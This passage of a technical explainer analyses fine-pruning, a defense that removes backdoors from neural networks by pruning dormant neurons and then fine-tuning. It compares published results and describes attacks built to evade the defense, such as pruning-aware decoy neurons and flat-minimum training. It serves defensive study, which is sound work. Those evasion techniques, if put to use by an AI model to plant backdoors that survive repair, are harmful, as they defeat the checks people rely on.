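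One pass per input is enough to rank the neurons, but measuring accuracy after every removal takes more. The formula that Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, give for their benchmark of attacks and defenses includes these measurements:

cost of pruning ∝ neurons pruned × batches of clean data × cost of one forward pass on a batch

If the defender of the speech network checked all 1,684 test recordings after deleting each of the 256 neurons, she would run 431,104 forward passes. That is still little computation for a network of that size, and she can easily reduce it. She can store the outputs of the last convolutional layer, which do not change for the neurons she keeps, and rerun only the fully connected layers. She can also remove neurons in groups, though this makes the stopping point less exact. According to *SoK*, papers on backdoor defenses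 almost never report execution time or memory use.

### Pruning alone against the three attacks

Liu and colleagues plotted clean accuracy and attack success against the fraction of neurons removed. In all three networks, the attack success rate stayed high until 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons were gone (174 to 210 neurons in the speech network), then fell sharply. Clean accuracy was still close to its original value at that point, so the networks had a lot of spare capacity.

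Stopping once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4% gave these results:

| System | Attack success before pruning | Attack success after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% |
| Traffic signs | 98% | 35% |

(The figures before pruning differ by about a point from those Liu and colleagues give elsewhere for the face and traffic-sign networks.)

Liu and colleagues call the pruned networks "immune" to the attacks, but this is accurate only for the face network. In the speech network, the attacker still gets the intended digit 13% of the time. Ordinary errors cannot explain this, because a network with a clean accuracy of about 95% would output the attacker's digit only about 0.6% of the time if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits. Some neurons that help the attack must therefore have ranked above neurons needed to classify clean speech,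 so the last two phases overlap in this network.

The 35% attack success rate for traffic signs is harder to interpret because the attack is untargeted. With clean accuracy at roughly 81% after pruning, it implies that the network classifies about 53% of stickered signs correctly, compared with almost none before. The sticker itself may explain part of the remaining gap between stickered and clean signs, since it also lowered the accuracy of Gu and colleagues' backdoor-free network, but the rest is still large enough to be a safety problem on the road.

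Liu and colleagues also trained each network with a single set of training choices. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020), a critique of how researchers test defenses, varied the learning rate, batch size, starting weights, optimizer and data preparation. With some combinations, fine-pruning failed on a network with the same sunglasses trigger because clean inputs also activated the backdoor neurons. The 0% result for faces therefore depends on how the attacker trained the network. Liu and colleagues also built an attack designed to evade pruning.

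### Choosing when to stop

The defender can measure only clean accuracy, so they have to guess how much of it to give up. This amount is the tolerance. Liu and colleagues could see the curves for both clean accuracy and backdoor success when they reported results for a tolerance of 4%, and they don't separately justify that figure.

In the worked example, a tolerance of 0.1 points is too tight. Removing H lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, so the defender stops and puts H back, and the attack still succeeds 58% of the time. A tolerance of 10 points is too loose, because she then prunes B as well, which lowers accuracy by almost five points and has no effect on the backdoor.

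Sometimes only a loose tolerance removes the backdoor. Suppose clean inputs activate channel E more strongly, so that its clean average is 1.20 and it ranks between B and D. After the defender removes C, F, A, H and B, accuracy is 91% and attack success is still 58%. With a tolerance of 4 points, she stops there. With a tolerance of 10 points, she also removes E, and the backdoor fails. Accuracy falls further, say to 88%, because clean inputs were using E. She cannot tell which of the two situations she is in.

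*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) covers networks that many participants train jointly without pooling their data. It reports that pruning a 50-neuron layer in a digit classifier, which had a backdoor that turned 9 into 0, reduced attack success only after clean accuracy had dropped.

The size of the validation set limits how tight the accuracy tolerance can be. A tolerance of 4 percentage points allows about 67 additional errors on 1,684 recordings, but only two on 50 images, which is TrojanZoo's default, so a third would end the pruning. Fifty images are also too few to rank neurons reliably when there are many classes. For example, 50 traffic signs from 43 classes include about one image per class, so a neuron that responds to only some images of a class may never fire.

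The same accuracy tolerance can allow very different amounts of pruning. The 2018 networks lost more than two thirds of a layer before accuracy suffered. In the Vision Transformer that *DF-LoGiT* tested, removing only 644 neurons, or 3.49% of those on the list, cut clean accuracy from 78.88% to 74.36%. This 4.52-point drop exceeded the intended limit of 4 points because the rule removed neurons in batches and stopped only after a batch crossed the limit.

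### Stopping rules in later implementations

These choices also affect later research. *SoK* found that fine-pruning is the third most common baseline (an older method that researchers compare their own with) in work on backdoor defenses. It also lists bias in the choice of settings among the field's problems. Some papers keep the 4-point rule, including *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which attacks spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. Others prune a fixed share of neurons or use a different tolerance.

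| Source | What it ranks | When pruning stops |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | last convolutional layer, by average activation | clean accuracy down by more than 4% |
| *DF-LoGiT* | neurons from all 12 transformer blocks, by activation | first batch that takes the loss past 4 points |
| *Temporal Poisoning* | second-to-last spiking layer, by firing rate on clean inputs | clean accuracy down by 4 points |
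| *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* | 50 neurons, in an order set by voting | accuracy down by over 1% between two tests |
| Wu and colleagues | last layer | clean accuracy down by 10% of its original value |
| *Poison-then-Hide* | late convolutional layers, by mean absolute activation | 20% of each layer |
| TrojanZoo | filters that stay dormant | a fixed share, with a default of 95% or 2% |

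Accuracy rules with similar wording can allow different losses. A loss of 4 percentage points takes a network from 80% to 76% accuracy, while a relative loss of 4% takes it to 76.8%. The rule for federated learning compares each test only with the previous one, so a slow decline never triggers it. A network that lost 0.8 points per round would be down 8 points after ten rounds, and pruning would continue.

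Pruning a fixed share of neurons avoids the need to measure accuracy, but it assumes that all networks have about the same amount of spare capacity, and Wu and Wang found that they do not. With their sensitivity ranking, attack success in a ResNet-18 became low only after they had pruned 5% of the neurons, while MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, lost a lot of clean accuracy if they pruned more than that. TrojanZoo gives two different defaults, 95% in the function's definition and 2% in the description below it. In a layer of 256 neurons, the first would delete 243 neurons and the second 5. Deleting 5 neurons, or 20% of the last convolutional layer, would have had no visible effect on the 2018 backdoors.

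Wu and Wang replaced the fixed share with a cutoff on the score their method gives each neuron. Any cutoff between 0.2 and 0.5 kept clean accuracy high and attack success low in all the architectures they compared. Their scores always lie between 0 and 1, but average activations have no common scale, so a cutoff on activation would not carry over between networks in the same way. They also suggest choosing settings by trying them on a known attack. A defender could choose the tolerance this way, but she would need a second backdoored network for the same task, which is a problem if she outsourced the training because she could not afford to do it herself.

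Researchers testing a defense have the trigger, so they can end up using it to decide when to stop pruning. BackdoorBench's *defense.fp*, the documentation for its fine-pruning code, describes saving the pruned network with the greatest difference between clean accuracy and attack success. In the worked example, this rule would pick the network without C, F, A, E and H, which is the best available, but no defender could apply the rule without the trigger. The same page lists a tolerance for clean accuracy among the settings, and the benchmark's supplement says this tolerance determines how many neurons to prune. If the code instead follows the rule based on attack success, its scores show what pruning could achieve with a perfectly chosen stopping point, and a real defender should expect to do worse.

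## Why the pruned network is then fine-tuned

Pruning leaves a smaller network that has lost some accuracy and may still contain part of the backdoor, so the defender then trains it further on clean data. This technique comes from transfer learning, where a user adapts a network trained for one task to a related one. Training starts from the existing weights instead of random ones and takes smaller steps, because the final weights should be close to the starting ones. Liu and colleagues continued until the network stopped improving.

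### Recovering accuracy and overwriting the backdoor

One of the two purposes of fine-tuning is to repair the damage from pruning. If the defender has deleted a channel that helped to recognize some clean inputs, further training adjusts the remaining channels to compensate.

The other purpose of fine-tuning is to weaken any part of the backdoor that pruning could not reach. In the variant of the worked example where clean inputs activate channel E strongly, the defender stops pruning before she reaches E, and the attack still succeeds 58% of the time. Because clean inputs activate E, training on them changes its weights, which may disrupt its response to the trigger. Liu and colleagues relied on this effect against their pruning-aware attack, which puts the whole backdoor on neurons that clean inputs also activate.

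Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested pruning and fine-tuning separately and together. They trained a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, and gave the defender clean images equal in number to 5% of the training set. The table shows attack success rates for five of the attacks they tested.

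| Attack | No defense | Pruning alone | Fine-tuning alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (a small patch) | 93.79% | 97.22% | 1.70% | 0.84% |
| Blended (a second image mixed into the first) | 97.71% | 99.31% | 82.22% | 8.32% |
| Input-aware (a different pattern for each image) | 98.35% | 99.90% | 65.85% | 10.95% |
| LF (a low-frequency pattern) | 99.06% | 99.78% | 93.89% | 21.32% |
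| Clean-label (poisoned images keep their correct labels) | 99.93% | 99.72% | 10.76% | 78.72% |

Pruning alone lowered these networks' clean accuracy by 9 to 12 points and left all five backdoors working. Fine-tuning then brought four of the networks back to within a point of their original accuracy and raised the fifth to six points above its original. It also largely removed the Blended, Input-aware and LF backdoors, which fine-tuning without pruning had left mostly in place. Pruning therefore helped against these three backdoors, even though it had no visible effect on them by itself. It made the defense worse against the clean-label attack, where fine-tuning alone worked much better.

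These gains may not carry over to other experiments. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (Wei, Liu and Zha, 2024) used the same benchmark, data set and architecture, and found that fine-pruning left attack success at 99.26% for Blended and 57.13% for BadNets.

How much accuracy fine-tuning restores depends on how much clean data the defender has. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of the downsides of backdoor defenses, found that fine-pruning networks without a working backdoor lowered their accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it. The user in the 2018 fine-pruning paper has her full training set, whereas later benchmarks usually give the defender about 5% of it.

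### The gradient of a dormant neuron

Fine-tuning alone can fail because it does not change neurons that clean inputs never activate. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Take one neuron in the last convolutional layer, with inputs xᵢ, incoming weights wᵢ, bias b, weighted sum z and activation a = φ(z). Neuron k in the next layer multiplies a by an outgoing weight vₖ and adds the result to its own sum, sₖ. If L is the loss on one clean input, the chain rule gives:

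∂L/∂vₖ = (∂L/∂sₖ) × a

∂L/∂wᵢ = [Σₖ (∂L/∂sₖ) × vₖ] × φ′(z) × xᵢ

The gradient for the bias is the second expression without xᵢ. The term φ′(z) is the slope of the ReLU function, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. (At exactly zero the slope is undefined, and software normally uses 0.)

If the neuron is dormant on this input, a is 0, so the gradients of its outgoing weights are 0. Its sum z is not positive, so φ′(z) is 0, which makes the gradients of its incoming weights and bias 0 too. If the neuron is dormant on every clean input, training on clean inputs doesn't change any of these parameters. The same holds for a channel that outputs zero at every position.

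The neuron from the earlier example, with weights 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 0.3, outputs 0 for the inputs 2 and 1, and 1.3 for the inputs 2 and 0. Suppose every clean input resembles the first pair and the trigger produces the second. With an outgoing weight of 4 to the attacker's class, the trigger adds 5.2 to that class's score. On clean inputs, the gradients for all three weights and the bias are zero, so after a thousand steps of fine-tuning the trigger still adds 5.2.

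Pruning starts by deleting the neurons that fine-tuning cannot change, and fine-tuning can then change the active neurons that pruning has to keep. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the two stages as complementary.

### Limits of the zero-gradient argument

The derivation requires a neuron's activation to be exactly zero on every clean input, but the defender ranks neurons by their average activation. A neuron with an average of 0.02 fires on at least some clean inputs, and those inputs can change its weights. Liu and colleagues describe the gradients as "close to 0".

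Weight decay also changes dormant neurons, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step whatever the gradient:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × gradient

Weight decay has little effect in a short run. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on about 2,500 images in batches of 256, or roughly 1,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.01. If λ is 0.0005, a common value, unused weights shrink by about 0.5% over the run. In the example above, the trigger's contribution would fall from 5.2 to about 5.15.

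A more serious limit is that the derivation covers only the weights attached to the dormant neuron. Fine-tuning the whole network changes the layers below, so the trigger may no longer push the neuron's sum above zero. It also changes how much other neurons contribute to the class scores, so the correct class may outscore the attacker's. In networks with batch normalization, fine-tuning usually re-estimates each channel's typical range from clean inputs, which can shift the channel's output even if its weights stay the same.

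Effects like these may explain why fine-tuning without pruning cut attack success on the face recognizer from 100% to 0%. By the zero-gradient argument, this backdoor should have survived. Either some clean faces activated the backdoor neurons, or changes elsewhere in the network disabled them. Liu and colleagues did not compare the weights before and after fine-tuning, so their experiment doesn't show which happened.

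### Small gradients throughout the network

Zhu and colleagues compared the weights of the Blended network from their table before and after fine-tuning. Most of its backdoor had survived, even at the learning rate used in its original training. In the last convolutional layer, the weights of most of the 512 neurons had barely changed in overall size.

They then ranked these neurons by how differently they responded to clean and triggered images, and measured the gradients on the first batch of fine-tuning. The gradients were small for all neurons and no larger for the ones most involved in the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues argue that the network already classified the clean images well, so there was little error left to correct. This explanation applies to active neurons as well as dormant ones, so clean inputs may update shared neurons only slightly, which weakens the case that fine-tuning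 will overwrite a backdoor on them.

It also suggests why pruning helped fine-tuning in their experiments even though pruning alone did not reduce attack success. Pruning lowered clean accuracy by about ten points, and the new errors probably produced larger gradients during fine-tuning. These could move the remaining weights further from their backdoored values. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

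They proposed a different form of fine-tuning, based on sharpness-aware minimization. Each step first looks for the small change ε to the weights w that most increases the clean loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that worse point:

minimize over w: the maximum over ε of L(w + ε)

The method lets larger weights change more, because neurons involved in the backdoor tended to have larger weights. Across ten attacks, average attack success was 38.81% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.47% after this method, with similar clean accuracy. The method calculates the perturbation ε from the gradient, so it does not perturb the weights of a strictly dormant neuron. Its success suggests that clean images activated the backdoor neurons at least slightly, or that perturbing the lower layers made those neurons fire.

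### Updating a neuron without erasing the backdoor

Even a large update may not remove a backdoor, because the clean loss does not measure the network's behavior on triggered inputs. Any damage to the backdoor is a side effect. In the earlier example, a neuron outputs at most 3 on clean inputs and 10 on triggered ones, and the score for the attacker's class is 2 × output − 8. If fine-tuning lowers the factor from 2 to 1.8, a triggered input still scores 10 instead of 12.

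Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, found that whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends on the poisoning ratio. They tested four attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with ratios from 0.5% to 20%. For three of the attacks, fine-tuning worked at ratios of 10% or more and failed at 5% or less. At 1%, the BadNets attack still succeeded 99.83% of the time after fine-tuning.

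To find out why, Min and colleagues projected the features that reach the network's final layer onto a two-dimensional plot. With the Blended attack at a 10% poisoning rate, triggered images formed a separate cluster. At 1%, they were mixed with clean images of the target class, so a final layer that recognized that class would also assign triggered images to it. This evidence covers only one attack, and such projections can distort distances.

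An experiment gave firmer support. Min and colleagues replaced the final layer with random weights, froze it and trained the rest of the network, which forced the features to change. Averaged over eight networks with ratios of 1% or 0.5%, the results were:

| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.68% | 89.94% |
| Retraining only the final layer | 94.35% | 90.91% |
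| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.61% | 74.36% |
| Random final layer, then training everything | 93.64% | 52.60% |
| Random final layer, frozen, then training the rest | 91.81% | 15.11% |

The last treatment cost almost three points of accuracy. Their final method, feature shift tuning, tries to reduce this cost. It starts from a random final layer and trains the whole network, but adds a penalty if the new final layer's weights w point in the same direction as the old ones:

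loss = error on clean data + α × (w · w_old)

The length of w stays fixed so that training cannot lower the penalty by scaling the weights, and α sets the penalty's strength.

Min and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning at a 10% ratio mitigates the Blended attack, but Zhu and colleagues still measured 82.22% attack success after it. Results also depended on the set-up in the 2026 audit. Fine-tuning brought BadNets below 5% attack success in all 11 networks trained with BackdoorBench, but in only 1 of the 8 that Xu and colleagues trained with their own code and a lower poisoning ratio.

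The learning rate is one possible cause of such differences. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) tested several rates for its own defense, which also uses fine-tuning. A rate of 0.001 gave the best clean accuracy but failed against the Blended and LF attacks, while 0.1 badly reduced clean accuracy. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) uses a schedule that moves between high rates, meant to make the network forget the trigger, and a low rate that preserves clean accuracy. The small learning rate that Liu and colleagues describe as usual for fine-tuning preserves accuracy but may also preserve the backdoor.

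### Distance from the backdoored weights

Wei and colleagues looked at where fine-tuning moves the weights. They fine-tuned networks with four kinds of backdoor, using all the clean samples available so that a shortage of data could not explain a failure. They then measured the loss along a straight line from the backdoored weights θ₀ through the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

θₜ = θ₀ + t × (θ₁ − θ₀)

At t = 1, where fine-tuning stopped, the clean loss had fallen, but the backdoor still worked for every attack except BadNets. Between t = 1 and t = 2, attack success dropped sharply with little loss of clean accuracy, so fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

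They argue that training on poisoned data leaves the weights near a minimum of the backdoor loss, where the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from the minimum. Their defense, D3, therefore pushes selected weights as far as possible from their starting values while penalizing any clean loss above a set limit. Against the Blended attack, it left attack success at 0.22%, compared with 96.11% after ordinary fine-tuning.

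Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, explain the problem using loss basins, regions of weight settings with low loss. They trained a curve of networks between a backdoored network and a slightly fine-tuned copy, and the backdoor survived along the curve, which suggests that both networks lay in the same basin. Their defense reorders the neurons in a copy of the backdoored network, which moves its weights far from the original's without changing its outputs. It then trains a curve between the two versions on clean data, takes a network from the middle and merges it back towards the original to recover accuracy. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found that backdoors can return after repair, which may also be because the repaired weights stay close to the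 backdoored ones.

### Starting weights chosen by the attacker

Liu and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker controls. The attacker could supply weights near a local minimum of the clean loss where the backdoor still works, and fine-tuning would then settle there. Liu and colleagues had no guarantee that an attacker could not find such weights.

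*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex and so has a single minimum. The loss of a deep network has many minima, so the proof does not apply to the networks that fine-pruning is meant to repair.

Wei and colleagues tested an attack that trains backdoored networks to reach flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, so that fine-tuning would have to move the weights further to leave them. After ordinary fine-tuning, BadNets succeeded 26.30% of the time at the lowest flatness setting and 71.24% at the highest, compared with 1.48% for standard BadNets. Flatness gave the Blended and WaNet attacks no clear advantage over their standard versions. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) found that ordinary backdoored networks converge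 to sharper minima than clean ones, so an attacker would have to seek out a flat minimum deliberately.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. With enough noise, the network must lose the backdoor, because fine-tuning becomes equivalent to training from random weights. They left open how much noise that would take. In 2023, Min and colleagues used a random final layer, which resembles an extreme version of this idea applied to one layer.

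Other defenses aim the disturbance at particular neurons. *PBP* (2024), a defense for malware classifiers, perturbs the weights before fine-tuning because otherwise the network "often converges back to the backdoored function", even when the fine-tuning data is clean. *BAN* (2024) instead applies noise during fine-tuning, chosen to increase the network's errors on clean inputs, and trains the network to give the correct label anyway. The noise tends to activate backdoor neurons, which avoids the zero-gradient problem because neurons that fire can receive updates.

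### The cost of fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning their networks took a few minutes on high-end graphics processors and that their AlexNet experiments finished within an hour, whereas training AlexNet from scratch takes more than six days. They argue that even on a processor ten times slower, fine-pruning would still take far less time than full training.

The six-day training time probably overstates how much time fine-tuning saves for the paper's speech network. Six days is plausible for training AlexNet on its original task, which used more than a million photographs, but the backdoored speech recognizer learned from only 3,300 recordings. The number of images processed is a fairer basis for comparison. BackdoorBench normally trains its CIFAR-10 networks for 100 epochs, so fine-tuning for 100 epochs on 5% of the data takes about a twentieth of the computation.

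Some later variants need more computation. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning calculates two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the time, while D3 adds only a distance calculation. Fine-tuning can also be much shorter than in these benchmarks. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests fine-pruning on models that process both images and text. It prunes only the adapter, one module of the model, then fine-tunes that module for two epochs on 1,000 clean samples.

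## Results on face, speech and traffic-sign classifiers

Pruning works on ordinary backdoors because training tends to place them on neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues asked whether an attacker who expected pruning could put clean and backdoor behaviour on the same neurons. They built a network like this for each of their three tasks, then tested fine-tuning and fine-pruning on these and the three original backdoored networks.

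### The pruning-aware attack

In a network with this kind of backdoor, the same small part of the last convolutional layer processes both clean and triggered inputs. The other neurons, which Liu and colleagues call decoys, stay dormant on both. A defender who prunes neurons in order of increasing clean activation removes the decoys first, which changes neither the network's behaviour on clean inputs nor the backdoor. Honestly trained networks also contain many dormant neurons, so the decoys do not reveal the attack.

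In the earlier example with eight channels, suppose C, F, A, E and H now output zero on every input, while B, D and G recognize clean inputs and also respond to the trigger. Deleting the five idle channels changes neither clean accuracy nor attack success. Deleting B lowers clean accuracy by five points and may still leave the attack working. A defender who tolerates a drop of at most four points then restores B and stops pruning, which leaves the backdoor intact.

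Activation measurements on the real networks fit this description. In the face network, about 84% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both clean faces and faces with the sunglasses. Of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of each of the other two networks, only about 3% (roughly 8) were active in the traffic-sign network and about 15% (roughly 38) in the speech network.

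Liu and colleagues say these networks have the same clean accuracy as the original backdoored ones, which is true to within half a percentage point for faces and speech. The traffic-sign network did worse than the original, with clean accuracy of 82.0% against 84.9% and attack success of 89.9% against 99.1%, perhaps because eight neurons are too few to handle both clean and backdoored inputs. Its lower accuracy would also have made it easier to detect.

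Pruning alone now did little, although it had largely or wholly disabled the original face and speech backdoors while lowering accuracy by only about four points. On faces, clean accuracy was below 23% by the time attack success dropped. On speech, bringing attack success down to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%, leaving it at about 44%. On traffic signs, clean accuracy fell and attack success stayed high. The defender would have no warning of this, because she could delete most of the layer without losing accuracy, as with an ordinary backdoor, and would stop when accuracy began to fall.

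### Both defenses against both attacks

Liu and colleagues then tested fine-tuning alone and fine-pruning on all six networks. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in percent.

| System | Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | original | 97.8 / 100 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.8 / 0 |
| Spoken digits | original | 99.0 / 77.0 | 99.0 / 43.5 | 98.8 / 2.0 |
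| Traffic signs | original | 84.9 / 99.1 | 85.7 / 92.1 | 87.3 / 28.8 |
| Faces | pruning-aware | 97.4 / 99.8 | 97.8 / 0 | 97.7 / 0 |
| Spoken digits | pruning-aware | 98.8 / 78.0 | 98.8 / 52.0 | 98.6 / 0 |
| Traffic signs | pruning-aware | 82.0 / 89.9 | 87.2 / 41.9 | 87.4 / 36.6 |

Fine-pruning had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, against every attack. It cut the success rate to 0% for both face backdoors and the pruning-aware speech backdoor, and to 2% for the original speech attack. It greatly weakened the traffic-sign attacks, but they still worked on a large share of signs.

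The original speech attack is the clearest case for combining the two stages. Its success rate was 13% after pruning alone, 43.5% after fine-tuning alone, and 2% after both. If each stage had removed the same share of the remaining successes as it did on its own, the combined rate would have been slightly higher, at about 7%. On traffic signs, pruning alone reduced the original attack's success rate to 35%, and adding fine-tuning lowered it only to 28.8%. Fine-tuning mattered more there for clean accuracy, which pruning had lowered to about 81%.

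Fine-pruning reduced accuracy very little. The largest loss in the table is 0.2 points, on the speech networks, which is three or four more mistakes on a test set of 1,684 recordings. In the abstract, Liu and colleagues report a loss of 0.4% for cases where attack success fell to 0%. The higher figure may come from comparing the repaired pruning-aware speech network, at 98.6%, with the original backdoored one, at 99.0%. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

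Fine-pruning raised accuracy on traffic signs by 2.4 points for the original backdoor and 5.4 points for the pruning-aware one. This is probably because training on stickered signs with random wrong labels had lowered the network's accuracy on clean signs, and further training on clean signs recovered part of the loss. Fine-tuning alone raised the accuracy of both traffic-sign networks for the same reason.

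### Where the explanation fits the results and where it doesn't

The zero-gradient argument predicts that fine-tuning alone will leave an ordinary backdoor in place and damage a pruning-aware one.

Fine-tuning alone was expected to weaken the pruning-aware attack but have little effect on the original one. Only the traffic-sign networks showed this pattern, with success rates after fine-tuning of 92.1% for the original attack and 41.9% for the pruning-aware one. On faces, fine-tuning removed both backdoors entirely. On speech, it left the original attack with a lower success rate (43.5%) than the pruning-aware one (52.0%).

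A second prediction is that fine-pruning and fine-tuning should give about the same result if pruning removes only decoys from a pruning-aware network. Liu and colleagues write that the two "work equally well" against this attack. The attack success rates are 0% for both methods on faces and close on traffic signs, at 41.9% and 36.6%. But on speech, the attack succeeded 52% of the time after fine-tuning and 0% after fine-pruning. Deleting neurons that play no part in clean or backdoor behaviour should not make a 52-point difference.

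One possible reason is that pruning deleted some of the shared neurons as well as the decoys. On the pruning-aware speech network, clean accuracy and attack success fell gradually and together during pruning, so a defender willing to lose a few points of clean accuracy would also reduce attack success a little. The new errors on clean speech would then have made fine-tuning change the remaining weights more, which may also be how pruning helped in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. Liu and colleagues did not examine this, and they don't report how many neurons they deleted before fine-tuning. The speech result is therefore good evidence that combining pruning with fine-tuning works, but weaker evidence for their explanation of why it works.

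### Accuracy on stickered signs

The traffic-sign rates are easier to judge as accuracy on signs that carry the sticker. Rearranging the formula for untargeted attack success gives:

accuracy on triggered inputs = accuracy on clean inputs × (1 − attack success rate)

For fine-pruning on the original attack, this is 0.873 × (1 − 0.288), or about 62%. The same calculation gives the following values for all six traffic-sign results.

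| Attack | Defense | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on stickered signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 84.9% | 0.8% |
| Original | fine-tuning | 85.7% | 6.8% |
| Original | fine-pruning | 87.3% | 62.2% |
| Pruning-aware | none | 82.0% | 8.3% |
| Pruning-aware | fine-tuning | 87.2% | 50.7% |
| Pruning-aware | fine-pruning | 87.4% | 55.4% |

Fine-pruning greatly improves accuracy on stickered signs, from under 1% to 62%. The network still misclassifies 38% of them, compared with 13% of clean signs.

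Liu and colleagues defend the remaining success rates of 29% and 37% on the grounds that an untargeted attacker has an easier task, because any wrong answer counts. This is partly right. Each sign has two wrong classes, so if the errors fell evenly between them, an attacker who wanted a particular wrong answer would get it about 19% of the time, though any wrong answer is dangerous for a car that reads signs. Ordinary errors cannot explain the remaining rate, because the success-rate formula excludes them. The sticker itself explains some of it. If it reduced the repaired network's accuracy by the same proportion as it did for Gu and colleagues' clean network, accuracy would fall from 87.3% to about 80%. It fell to 62%, so about 17 points of the loss probably come from what is left of the backdoor.

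The difference in difficulty also affects how to read the 0% attack success rates for faces and speech. A targeted success rate counts only the attacker's chosen wrong answer, so the repaired face network could identify everyone in the sunglasses as some third person and still score 0%. Later researchers report accuracy on triggered inputs separately, as robust accuracy. *Adversarial Feature Map Pruning for Backdoor* (2024), for instance, reports a defense that left attack success at 2.86% and robust accuracy at 87.40% on CIFAR-10, and describes low robust accuracy as a common weakness of earlier defenses. Liu and colleagues do not report robust accuracy for faces or speech, and it cannot be calculated from a targeted success rate.

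### The utility matrix

To decide which defense a user should choose, Liu and colleagues treated the problem as a game. The defender picks fine-tuning or fine-pruning, the attacker picks the original or the pruning-aware attack, and the defender's score, or utility, is:

utility = clean accuracy − attack success rate

The game is zero-sum, so the attacker's utility is the negative of the defender's. For the defender, a perfect network with no backdoor scores 1, and a network with high clean accuracy and a fully working backdoor scores about 0. Liu and colleagues published the matrix for speech. The entries below for faces and traffic signs are calculated from their results with the same formula.

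| System | Defense | Original attack | Pruning-aware attack | Defender's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.468 |
| Spoken digits | fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 | 0.968 |
| Traffic signs | fine-tuning | −0.064 | 0.453 | −0.064 |
| Traffic signs | fine-pruning | 0.585 | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| Faces | fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| Faces | fine-pruning | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.977 |

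On speech and traffic signs, fine-pruning scores higher than fine-tuning whichever attack the defender faces, so the defender doesn't need to guess which one was used. On faces the two defenses are level, with a difference of 0.001, or about 13 of the 12,830 test images, and fine-tuning involves one step fewer. Liu and colleagues cite speech and traffic signs to conclude that fine-pruning is always the defender's best strategy, but their results on faces give no reason to prune.

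Fine-Pruning also argues that an attacker who expects fine-tuning should use the original attack. This is true on traffic signs, where the original attack drives the defender's utility below zero. On speech, the pruning-aware attack is the better choice because it leaves the defender with a utility of 0.468 instead of 0.555.

The formula treats one point of clean accuracy as worth exactly one point of attack success. A user might reasonably weigh them differently, depending on how often she expects triggered inputs and how much harm they would do. Adding a weight λ to the attack success rate shows how much this matters:

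utility = clean accuracy − λ × attack success rate

On traffic signs, fine-pruning has higher accuracy and lower attack success than fine-tuning against both attacks, so it is better for any positive λ. On speech, its accuracy is 0.002 lower and its attack success is at least 0.415 lower, so it is better whenever λ is above about 0.005. A user would prefer fine-tuning there only if they cared roughly 200 times or more as much about clean accuracy as about the backdoor.

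The matrix's omissions are a bigger problem than the weighting. It leaves out pruning alone, which needs less computation than fine-tuning. Against the original attacks, pruning alone would score roughly 0.82 on speech and 0.46 on traffic signs, well ahead of fine-tuning on both, but the pruning-aware attack removes that advantage. The matrix also has no column for an attacker who expects fine-pruning itself. The pruning-aware attack counters only the pruning stage, so the 2018 experiments do not show how the full method holds up against an attacker who has planned for both stages. Still, they did include an informed attacker, which many later papers did not. Only about 58% of the 183 defenses that *SoK* covers came with such a test.

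### Limits of the experiments

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and that they could not be sure the defense would work on recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text one element at a time. The speech and traffic-sign networks are also similar to each other, since both have five convolutional layers, the last with 256 neurons.

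The speech and traffic-sign data sets are small. The face data set is larger, but fine-tuning alone was enough to remove its backdoor. The face attack poisoned a large share of the images, with altered labels on about 14% of them. Min and colleagues later found fine-tuning much less reliable at low poisoning ratios, so the face result might be different with fewer poisoned images.

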